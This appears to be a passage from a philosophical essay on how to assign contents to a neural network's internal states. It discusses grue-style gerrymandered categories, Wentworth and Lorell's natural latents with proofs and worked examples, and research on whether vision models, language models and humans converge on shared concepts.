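Restrictions on encodings help with the first two criteria. Without them, the information criterion is trivial, because even an untrained network's activations carry information about dogs if they lose nothing about a photograph. To test the use criterion, researchers can remove a feature and see what changes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing many unstable features affected GPT-2's predictions only modestly, while removing far fewer stable ones harmed them more. Geiger and colleagues add that what a state represents depends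 partly on the algorithm the network implements, so a loose standard for implementation may allow too many claims about representation.

The error criterion is weaker than it looks. Suppose that the dog state comes on for dogs, for foxes at dusk and for wolves in snow. It then carries information about each of the following properties, and we can suppose that the network uses it to print "dog":

| Candidate content | What counts as an error |
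|---|---|
| *dog* | foxes at dusk, wolves in snow |
| *dog, or fox seen at dusk* | wolves in snow |
| *dog, or wolf in snow* | foxes at dusk |
| *dog, or fox seen at dusk, or wolf in snow* | nothing seen so far |

The criterion counts against at most the last candidate, which counts every mistake as correct. The two contents that count only one kind of mistake as correct pass all three tests, as *dog* does. An interpreter who wants to choose *dog* therefore still needs a ranking of contents.

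### Definitions in the network's own features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that we understand observations when an explanation lets us state them more briefly and predict new ones. They add that not every short description qualifies, since a compressed computer file need not be easier to understand than the original. One could go further than they propose and rank *contents* by length, using the network's features as the vocabulary. This would avoid both the problem of missing definitions in physics and the arbitrary choice of English as the vocabulary.

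Suppose the classifier has features for fur, a blunt muzzle, a pointed muzzle and dim light. *Dog* might then be "fur and a blunt muzzle", while *dog, or fox seen at dusk* needs the extra words "or fur and a pointed muzzle and dim light". *Dog* therefore counts as more natural because its definition is shorter, as we hoped.

But the calculation works only because we have already decided what the four features mean. If the feature labelled "blunt muzzle" stands for *blunt muzzle, or pointed muzzle in dim light*, the short definition picks out dogs and also foxes seen in dim light. The network combines its features by the same rule on either reading, so we can't use the rule's length to decide which reading is right. Ranking contents this way is circular unless something else already determines the features' contents.

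An interpreter who tries to avoid the circle by treating each feature as only a name for whatever activates it can no longer say that the network makes errors. The dog state is itself a feature, so "whatever activates the dog state" has the shortest possible definition, a single word. That property includes every fox at dusk and snowy wolf that has fooled the network, so the dog state's response to them no longer counts as an error. Excluding the dog state from the vocabulary only moves the problem back a layer, where the same question arises about the muzzle feature.

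The circle might be harmless if some early features got their contents some other way. One candidate is Williams's account of perception, on which a state represents what it has the function of responding to. Definition length could then be used to extend those contents to later layers, but any gerrymandering in the early contents would carry over to every later layer.

### What the network generalises

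Another standard relies on a network's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some of the many patterns that fit any set of training examples equally well. We could count a property as natural for a network to the extent that networks of that kind apply it to new cases after training on only some of its instances. This is close to Weatherson's naturalness for learning, but with the network's inductive biases in place of ours.

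We can apply the standard without circularity by training networks and observing what they do. Suppose engineers train 100 copies of the classifier from different seeds, on photographs that include no foxes at dusk. When they show the copies some dusk foxes, the dog state comes on in 10 of them. *Dog* is the property that this kind of network usually generalises to, so those 10 are making a mistake. Probing offers indirect evidence that such differences are measurable. When Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on fewer sentences, the probes kept most of their accuracy on parts of speech but lost more of it on random labels. The batch version of Voita and Titov's measure also gives better scores when a probe learns from less data.

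The drawback is that naturalness then depends on how engineers built and trained the network. If the dog state came on for dusk foxes in all 100 copies, perhaps because the images were too coarse to show a muzzle in poor light, the gerrymandered property would be the natural one for these networks and none of them would be wrong. Whether a network is mistaken also depends on which networks we count as the same kind. The 10 unusual copies are mistaken if we group them with the other 90, but if they share some detail of their starting weights, we could treat them as a separate kind and call them correct.

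Räz gives reasons to expect this dependence in real networks. A network has limited space for concepts, so the ones it learns depend on that space and on the categories it has to predict. The concept of horns is useful to a network that must recognise cows, but is no positive help in recognising cats and dogs. Räz compares this to work by Zaslavsky and colleagues, which found that languages divide up the colours differently, but that each division is close to the most accurate one possible for its number of words. By analogy, two networks could have different concepts because one had more space, and neither set would be more natural than the other.

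Dependence on the network is easier to accept than dependence on English, because a classifier with a different design or training might respond differently to the same photographs. Its inductive bias therefore belongs in an explanation of what it does, unlike the English dictionary. For Lewis, however, *green* is more natural than *grue* regardless of who is thinking about it. If naturalness depended on a network's inductive bias, *grue* would count as natural for a network that reliably learned it from green emeralds. An interpreter who disagreed would have to appeal to something outside the network, such as the structure of the world it learned from.

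## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis add?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary of a complicated system that leaves out most of its detail and keeps what helps to predict other things. Wentworth thinks the world itself makes some abstractions natural, so that many different kinds of mind will learn them from the same surroundings. If he is right, an interpreter can prefer some contents for a network's states over others for a reason that does not depend on English, the network's training or definitions in the language of physics.

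### Three claims in one

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A mouse running from a cat can use the cat's position and direction, but not the position of each hair, because noise soon wipes out any effect a hair has on its surroundings. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth counts convergence as a mathematical claim and the other two as empirical.

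The world could contain good summaries without minds agreeing on them. For example, any small patch of a rotating gear is enough to estimate the gear's speed and temperature. One mind might track both separately, another only the speed multiplied by the temperature, and a third only the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature. Convergence therefore has to mean that minds settle on a fairly small set of distinct summaries rather than the endless mixtures in between. Minds could also converge on summaries that people do not have, which would make convergence true and human-compatibility false.

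One argument that people, at least, share a restricted set of concepts comes from how children learn words. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* describes a child whose visual input at any moment is a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into "yes" and "no", each of which is a candidate concept. Each labelled example rules out at most half of the candidates, so a child who started with all of them would need 2^1,000,000 examples to learn one word. That is more than the number of atoms in the known universe, but real children need only a handful of examples.

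So nearly all the narrowing of candidates happens before the child hears the word. This is empirical evidence for Lewis's idea that only some contents are eligible. But it does not show that the world causes the narrowing, because children might simply inherit similar brains with similar biases. The mathematics of natural latents is an attempt to specify when agreement would follow from the structure of the observations themselves.

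### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin with Quine's 1975 argument that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. They then ask which parts of one theory must still have a counterpart in the other.

In their set-up, Alice and Bob each learn a probabilistic model of the same observations. The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or the same place at two times. Alice's model gives each combination of observations the same probability as Bob's does. Each model also includes latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help explain the observations. For example, a model of a loaded die's rolls might include a latent variable for how the die is weighted. Alice's latent variables may be completely different from Bob's.

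A natural latent, which I'll write as Λ, has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × P(x₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The weighting of the die is a mediator, because the rolls are independent of one another once we know the weighting. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with small patches from a photograph of a bicycle, any one of which reveals the bicycle's colour. A mediator contains at least the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant variable contains at most that information, so a natural latent, which is both, contains exactly the shared information.

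Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, gives the example of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but nobody can work it out from one flip.

### Why translation needs a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. They compare the mediator to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so we can also find it there.

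In the exact case, a short proof shows that a mediator Λ determines any redundant variable R. Let *p* be the probability that R equals *r* given some value of Λ. R can be computed from X₁ alone, as f₁(X₁), and from X₂ alone, as f₂(X₂), so R equals *r* exactly when f₁(X₁) = *r* and f₂(X₂) = *r*. Given Λ, these two events are independent and each has probability *p*, so both happen with probability *p*². That is also the probability that R equals *r*, so *p* = *p*², and *p* must be 0 or 1. Since this holds for every *r*, the value of Λ determines the value of R.

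The second theorem is about translation. Suppose that Alice's latent variable is a mediator, and that she wants a guarantee that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob happens to use. She has this guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent:

1. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant. Bob's variable is a mediator, so by the first theorem it determines Alice's.
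2. If Alice has the guarantee, it has to cover every mediator that Bob could use, including X₁ itself. X₁ counts as a mediator because, once we know X₁, there is nothing more for X₂ to tell us about it. So Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the two variables determine each other, so they translate one-to-one. Quine's observation still holds for the rest of the two models, which may differ in any way that doesn't change the predictions.

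### Two thousand flips of a coin

Real cases meet the two conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, to quantify how far a variable falls short. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and something already certain has an entropy of 0. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, one variable approximately determines another if knowing the first reduces the entropy of the second almost to 0.

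In their worked example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, since the second batch almost always has the same median as the first.

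Wentworth and Lorell measured the error as the uncertainty Carol would still have about the first median if she had seen only the second batch. This uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. They checked this with a rough estimate. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 6 per cent, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

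Their theorem bounds how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the median. The bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave it to the reader to show that a more careful argument lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times the actual uncertainty here, but still small.

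The median is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because two coins that both favour heads may do so to different degrees. A good natural latent for the two batches must specify the approximate bias without including too much information. In the earlier post's example of many rolls of a loaded die, the exact average frequencies don't qualify, because anyone who knew them and saw all but one of the rolls could work out the missing roll.

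### Temperature

Gas at equilibrium in a sealed container is a physical example of a system with a natural latent. Each chunk of gas contains a huge number of molecules, so measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and all the chunks give nearly the same estimate. Molecules move chaotically, so their motions in one chunk carry almost no information about a distant chunk beyond what the temperature provides. Temperature is therefore, to a very good approximation, a natural latent. If the pressure is also unknown, the natural latent is the pair of temperature and pressure.

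Other physicists might describe the gas in strange ways and still have to include its temperature. Bob might track every molecule in the space between two chunks, or use a variable that combines the temperature and pressure with an unrelated die roll. Each of these mediates between the chunks, so each determines the temperature. But a variable that records only whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant and leaves out information that the chunks share.

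### A test on flowers

The semantics post tests the idea on a well-known dataset of about 150 irises, with four measurements for each flower. It runs a standard clustering algorithm twice, from different random starting points, and treats the two results as Alice and Bob. Each run gives every flower a cluster label. The post then checks whether these labels are natural latents, and so whether the two runs in effect learned the same categories.

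Mediation held exactly in both models, because the algorithm assumes that the four measurements are independent within a cluster. Redundancy was tested by calculating how much information about a flower's label is lost when one measurement is missing, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.177 bits. These losses were added to the uncertainty that remained about each label given all four measurements. The result was that someone who knows the second run's label can have at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about the first's, and at most 0.444 bits in the other direction. The measured uncertainty was 0.222 bits both ways, out of about 1.57 bits in each set of labels, so the two runs mostly agreed.

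This supports the theory only a little. The algorithm assumed the independence that the theory needs, which may not hold for real flowers. Both runs also started with the same four measurements. The two models made slightly different predictions about new flowers, whereas the theorem assumes identical predictions. The post acknowledges that the theory could not yet handle approximate agreement on this point.

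### Is grue a natural latent?

The next few paragraphs apply Wentworth and Lorell's definitions to grue, which they do not discuss. They do discuss systems that change over time. If part of a system's state is almost certain to last while the rest gets thoroughly mixed up, the lasting part is a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. An emerald's colour seems to be such a lasting part.

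Suppose that a dealer has a large crate of stones. Someone examines 100 of them before the date in the definition of "grue", and another 100 after it. Call the two batches X₁ and X₂. Within each batch, all the stones have the same colour, either green or blue. Stones are "bleen", in Goodman's companion term, if they are blue and someone has examined them before the date, or green and nobody has. Two minds give the possible outcomes these probabilities:

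| First batch, second batch | In other words | Mind that expects colour to last | Mind that expects a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green | all green | 1/2 | 0 |
| blue, blue | all blue | 1/2 | 0 |
| green, blue | all grue | 0 | 1/2 |
| blue, green | all bleen | 0 | 1/2 |

For the mind in the third column, the natural latent is whether the stones are all green or all blue. Either batch reveals this, and once it is known, the other details of one batch, such as the sizes of the stones, give no information about the other batch. This mind has no use for the category "all grue", since it is already sure that the stones are not all grue. For the mind in the last column, the natural latent is whether the stones are all grue or all bleen, and "all green" is the useless category.

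The two minds make the same predictions about the first batch but not about the two batches together, and the theorem applies only to minds that agree on both. Which latents are natural therefore depends on the predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities assigned to all the observations, including future ones. Goodman asked which of these distributions a reasonable person should have after seeing green emeralds, and the theorem assumes that this question has already been answered.

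A mind may also be unsure whether the colour will change between the batches. If it thinks the chance of a change is 1 per cent, the colour of the first batch is still a natural latent, with a redundancy error of about 0.08 bits. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the error is a full bit and the two batches have nothing in common for a natural latent to capture.

Wentworth could reply that the distribution that matters is the one in the world, and that temperature is a natural latent because of how gases behave, whoever is watching. Emeralds keep their colour in our world, so *green* is natural and *grue* is not. This reply avoids tying naturalness to a network's inductive bias, but it doesn't solve the interpreter's problem. To find out what concept a network has, an interpreter needs to know how the network expects emeralds to behave, and a network that expects their colour to switch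 has organised its predictions around *grue*, even if it is wrong to do so.

The same reasoning applies to dusk foxes. If we photograph an animal at noon and again at dusk, we can tell from either photograph whether it is a dog. But if the animal is a fox, the category *dog, or fox seen at dusk* applies to it only in the dusk photograph, so there is no single answer that both photographs could reveal. The redundancy requirement therefore rules this category out, at least for a mind that expects an animal to stay the same species between noon and dusk.

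### Comparison with Lewis

Lewis's naturalness is a feature of properties themselves, and it favours *green* over *grue* even in a world where emeralds do turn blue, whereas whether a variable is a natural latent depends on a probability distribution and on how the world is divided into parts. *Abstractions are not Natural* belongs to a line of criticism that holds that abstractions depend on the observer, and the observer's situation could matter to how the world is divided. For example, two chunks of gas share a temperature, but a creature that could observe only single molecules would find almost nothing in common between one observation and the next.

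This relativity is an advantage for everyday properties. A hidden layer of particles beneath the quarks would lengthen Lewis's definition of *dog*, but it would not affect natural latents as long as the probabilities of the observations stayed the same. Temperature would be as natural in one of Williams's Pythagorean worlds as in ours, and so would any category that is natural for the two photographs.

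Yet it is not clear that *dog* qualifies. We cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, so *dog* is not redundant across a dog's atoms. We could instead require that most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms be enough to recognise the animal. But the hoped-for theorem then fails, because someone could encode a message across many variables so that any 2 per cent of them together reveal it while any one reveals nothing. This encoding needs enormously complicated individual variables, so limiting their size might make the theorem hold, but this is a conjecture.

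Larger parts make redundancy easier to satisfy and mediation harder. Two tissue samples from a dog both contain its DNA, so either is enough to identify it as a dog. But the samples also share information about its sex, its breed and the rest of its genome, which *dog* leaves out, so the natural latent is closer to the whole genome. *Dog* is a function of that latent, but so is *dog, or male fox*. Both are redundant, and by the first theorem any mediator that Bob uses determines both. Gerrymandered categories that rely only on shared information therefore translate as well as ordinary ones.

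The semantics post suggests a way to exclude them, because it treats a word's meaning as a single value of a natural latent, such as "this flower is in cluster 2". If animals fell into clusters whose features were independent within each species, *dog* would be one value of the latent, and *dog, or fox* would be two values joined together. But dogs with longer legs also tend to be heavier, so the latent would have to distinguish sizes and breeds as well as species, and *dog* would also be many values joined together. The post does not claim to solve this problem, and it says that cluster labels are not rich enough to give the meanings of most everyday words.

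Lewis's naturalness and the naturalness of latents both come in degrees. Lewis didn't say how to weigh length of definition against fit. Natural latents have two errors, one for mediation and one for redundancy, both measured in bits, and the bound in the translation theorem counts the redundancy error twice, which gives them relative weights. But that bound is on how badly a translation between two minds might go. It is a further claim that a variable with a smaller error is a better candidate for what a word means.

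Lewis wanted naturalness to help fix reference, and this is where natural latents differ from it most. A natural latent is a variable whose value depends on how things are, so two descriptions that are true in exactly the same circumstances correspond to one variable. In Quine's example, a rabbit is present exactly when attached rabbit parts are, so a model cannot have one as a natural latent without the other. The sensible and permuted interpretations of "Rex is a dog" are also true in the same circumstances. Natural latents can therefore count against some gerrymandered rival interpretations, but never against a permuted one.

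The theorem guarantees that Alice can translate between her variable and Bob's, but it assumes we already know which observations both models are about. If we reinterpreted Bob's X₁ and X₂, the content of his latent would change too, much as the content of B2 in the circuit that compares pairs depends on what its inputs represent. Someone who thinks that "Rex" really refers to Rex, and that this matters, still needs Lewis's naturalness or some substitute.

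### The 2023 critique and later work

Three researchers who reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023 found the general idea plausible but thought the mathematics supported less of it than readers might assume. Wentworth accepted several of their criticisms. Some of the criticisms no longer apply because the theory has since changed.

One complaint was that the theorems of the time described what happens at infinite distance, whereas ordinary abstractions are useful at moderate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems largely resolve this complaint because they apply to two finite sets of observations and quantify the error, as in the coin example. They also address the complaint that some of the central claims had only sketched proofs.

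Proofs in this area can still go wrong. The strict definition of redundancy above requires each part to determine the latent. A looser version, the stochastic natural latent, requires only that each part give as much information about the latent as both parts together. Suppose a coin has its exact bias printed on it and is flipped in two batches of 200. Neither batch reveals every digit of the label, but each supports about the same estimate of it, so the full label is approximately a stochastic natural latent. Whether the label is above or below one half nearly meets the strict definition.

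The looser kind is easier to find in data, since one only has to look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about the strict kind, so it matters whether finding a loose one guarantees that a strict one exists. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* ("∃" means "there exists") presented a proof that a strict one does exist, with comparable error. One step of the proof turned out to be invalid, and its authors could not repair it. They published a new proof in August 2026.

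The reviewers' objection about the choice of variables is harder to answer. Suppose that two particles always stay close together, either both to the left of a line or both to the right. Each particle's position shows which side the other is on, so the positions share information. Physicists describe such a pair by the two positions, but also by the midpoint and the gap between the particles. If the gap is independent of the midpoint, these two numbers share no information, and the natural latent disappears.

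Wentworth answers that the causal structure of the universe provides a preferred division, into what happens at different places and times, and that any mind will discover it. The semantics post also relies on this assumption. One of the reviewers doubted that it was enough, because it is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass, even though this mixes together what happens in different places. The 2025 paper does not settle this, since it assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on some division of the observations. Lewis also had to privilege one class of properties from the start, so the dispute about eligibility has reappeared as a dispute about which parts to compare.

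*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of how to choose latent variables, which shares the aims of Wentworth's theory and may eventually help. In one of its examples, the latent variables are the biases of several dice, and each observation gives information about some of the dice. This example is closer to everyday life than one in which a single quantity is present in every part of a system. The theory also gives conditions under which two agents will end up with the same latent variables. The first mathematical comparison with natural latents dates from March 2026.

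The objection that matters most for neural networks, which Wentworth accepted in full, is that information theory ignores how hard it is to extract information. A well-encrypted message still contains the whole original message mathematically, but nobody can read it without the key. So even if a network's state determines the natural latent that Alice cares about, the function that connects them may be far too complicated for anyone to find or for the network to use. The theorem guarantees that some translation exists, just as Sutter's theorem guarantees that some alignment map exists, but neither theorem limits how complicated the translation or map may be.

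The network also has to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A language model predicts its observations, which are pieces of text, so we could ask whether its states mediate between the two halves of a document. An image classifier predicts a label and assigns no probabilities to photographs, so it has no distribution over X₁ and X₂ to compare with Alice's. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for it, and the case for expecting natural latents is more informal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity for passing on information will tend to keep the smallest variable that still connects its observations, and that one that must cope with missing or faulty inputs will tend to track whatever many inputs reveal. A natural latent, where one exists, fits both descriptions. They offer this as an intuition about what training and evolution tend to produce, and only experiments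 on trained networks can show how often it is correct.

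## Do networks and humans arrive at the same concepts?

Wentworth's hypothesis implies that networks with different designs and training should end up with much the same concepts as each other and as people. Whether they do matters for labelling features in English. That practice looked arbitrary when the only reason for it was that English happens to have a word for dogs. It would look less arbitrary if many kinds of network, trained on many kinds of data, kept learning the category the word stands for.

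### How to compare two networks

Two networks rarely have the same number of units, and separately trained copies of one design use their units differently, so comparing activations unit by unit tells us little. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used a mutual nearest-neighbour score, which one calculates as follows:

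1. Run both networks on the same *n* inputs and record the activations.
2. For each input, list the *k* other inputs whose activations are most similar to its own in the first network. Make the same list for the second network.
3. Count the inputs that appear on both lists and divide by *k*.
4. Average the results over all the inputs.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares a vision network with a language model by giving Wikipedia pictures to one and their captions to the other. Each picture and its caption are scored by the fraction of their *k* nearest neighbours that the two networks share. For example, if *k* is 10 and a picture of a spaniel has two neighbours in common with its caption, the score is 0.2. Two unrelated networks would average *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

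Other measures use every pair of inputs. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher measures how far apart the inputs in each pair are in each network, then calculates how well the two sets of distances correlate. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. Its result depends mostly on the few directions along which the activations vary most.

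These scores cannot rule out a permuted interpretation, because they would stay the same if we reinterpreted what the pictures and captions are about. They do provide evidence about whether a network's contents are gerrymandered, because they measure which things the network groups together.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. They proposed that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the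 Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The shadows here stand for pictures and text.

They gave three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency gets stronger as they grow.

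They also proved a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by predicting whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to *a* and *b* approaches

log [ *P*(*a*, given that *b* is nearby) / *P*(*a*) ]

plus a constant. If dog leads appear in 1 per cent of all scenes but in 20 per cent of scenes near a dog, the similarity of leads and dogs is log 20, or about 3. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for captions, so a vision network and a language model that both learn in this way end up with the same similarities.

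Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. Thousands of pictures fit the caption "a dog on a lead", and Huh and colleagues doubted that language could convey the sight of a total solar eclipse, or that a picture could convey the claim that one believes in freedom of speech. They expected such gaps to limit the agreement between networks, and found that more detailed captions raised it. The highest agreement they measured between vision and language networks was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the shortfall was noise or a real difference.

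### What remains after correction

Larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. First, the CKA score of two unrelated networks rises as the number of units per layer grows relative to the number of inputs. Second, deeper networks have more layers to compare. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and researchers usually report the score of the best pair, which is partly due to chance.

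Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, and calculate the best score again. After many shuffles, they take the score that only about 5 per cent of them exceed as a threshold. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14/0.98, or about 0.14.

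Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the inputs and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore built a score that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 inputs, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two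 networks share. All 204 pairs scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher.

The set of links is less global than it sounds, though. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links are local. This may partly explain why the new score correlates so closely with the nearest-neighbour score (0.968).

You and your colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. In the table, a strictness of 1 is the most lenient setting, and the second column shows the credit for a link that is 10 per cent longer in one network than in the other.

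| Strictness setting | Credit for a 10 per cent difference | Neighbour score remaining (%) | Link score remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Stricter settings are bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also faded, so making networks larger does not seem to bring them much closer on exact distances.

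All these results rest on 1,024 pictures, so few that neighbours may have little in common. If the set contains only one spaniel, its nearest neighbour may be a sheep in both networks because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from which neighbours come to 15 million. The ten-neighbour score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in sets of a million or more, so enlarging the set does not eliminate agreement in general. In a larger set, a vision model's nearest neighbour for a car might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption naming the same make.

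When Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1 per cent of the set, the score stayed stable as the set grew, and better language models matched vision models more closely, as Huh and colleagues had found. With ten neighbours among a million, that trend disappeared. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories, but there is little evidence that they share finer ones.

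Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. On a standard set of photographs sorted into classes, vision models from different families had an RSA score of about 0.82 with one another. Similarity between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level between vision models, and it stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

This evidence helps with the easy cases for the dog state. If many kinds of networks group dogs with dogs and teapots with teapots, the state is unlikely to represent a mix of the two. Ruling out *dog, or fox seen at dusk* requires agreement about a much finer boundary. Vision models do agree with one another at that level, but they could all be grouping foxes seen at dusk with dogs.

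### Comparisons with people

Agreement between networks would not show that people share their concepts. Huh and colleagues made one direct comparison with people, using colour. They arranged colours by how they occur together in photographs, and separately by the distances between colour words in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The match is striking for models that have only read text, but people wrote that text and engineers design colour cameras around human eyes, so both sources may already reflect human colour vision.

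Psychologists also ask people which of three pictured objects is the odd one out. Researchers can run the same test on a network by finding the two pictures with the most similar activations and treating the third as the odd one. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and others compared many vision networks with people in this way. A network's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched human choices, while its training data and objective mattered much more. This is evidence against the idea that making networks larger is enough to bring their choices closer to people's. In 2025, Florian Mahner and others found that the choices of a network trained on natural images depended mainly on how objects look, while people's choices depended more on what the objects are.

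Researchers also compare networks with brains, usually by fitting a function that predicts a person's or an animal's brain responses from a network's activations for the same inputs. Huh and colleagues cite work from 2014 onwards in which networks that perform better on visual tasks also predict brain responses better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test of the Platonic hypothesis from this. If models approach an ideal representation of reality as they become larger and more capable, and brains have such a representation too, then larger and more capable models should match brains better.

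A positive result would be ambiguous, because a language model might come to resemble people's brains through training on what they write. Some of the measured resemblance can also come from the fitted function, much as a powerful probe can contribute to its own accuracy. Gröger and colleagues cite research suggesting that fits with very many dimensions inflate resemblance scores and may fail to identify the models that really resemble brains.

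Averages over many inputs also hide differences between them. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how much vision models agree on each image. Choosing images by this measure can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models. So average agreement can be high even if models disagree on the unusual cases that separate a sensible content from a gerrymandered one.

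### Patterns that people do not see

Networks use some patterns that people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and others, who studied these patterns in 2019, called a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives even the most damaging tiny change to each image. Fur and ears are fairly robust because changing them visibly alters the image. A faint texture may be useful but not robust.

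To show that such features exist, they altered each training photograph very slightly so that an existing network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary ones. With ten classes and randomly chosen wrong labels, the new network classified about 63 per cent correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing. Its training labels looked wrong to people, so it must have learned much of this ability from features that people could not see.

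The result also helps explain why a tiny alteration that fools one network often fools others. If separately trained networks learn the same features, invisible to people, an attack on those features works against all of them. Networks can thus converge on features that people do not share.

Later work narrowed the conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran showed in the same year that some alterations fool a network without containing any useful feature. A new network trained on them learns nothing that helps with ordinary photographs. In 2023, Ang Li and others found that invisible features useful to a network trained on labels are of little use to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of images. Visible features were useful under every method they tried, so the invisible features may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

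The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that these features bring back Goodman's problem about *grue*. The same labelled photographs support both a rule about ears and muzzles and a rule about an invisible texture. People project the first rule to new cases and would never think of the second. But predictions based on *grue* fail after the date in its definition, whereas the texture continues to predict labels correctly for new photographs of the same sort. We therefore cannot dismiss the texture as we dismiss *grue*, unless we count a pattern as unreal because people do not notice it.

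Buckner asked whether such features are proper objects of scientific study or artefacts of the way networks process images. A lens flare is an artefact in this sense. It is in the photograph and may indicate where the sun was, but anyone who took it for an object in the scene would be mistaken.

### Three explanations of convergence

Networks might converge because the world has a structure that any good learner will find, because they learn from data that people made, or because they share designs and objectives.

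Shared design cannot be the whole explanation, since Huh and colleagues found similar representations in models with different designs and objectives. But nearly all of these models learn by small adjustments to their weights and tend towards simple solutions. Li's result shows that the training method affects which features a network uses.

The sceptical case rests mostly on the training data, which people produce. They photograph what interests them, from the angles they like, with cameras that record roughly the light they can see, and language models read what people write about the same things. Two networks may therefore agree because both were trained on samples of one source, the human internet. Simple features such as edge detectors may be an exception, because they are close to the best way of coding any image, but that argument does not apply to concepts such as *dog*.

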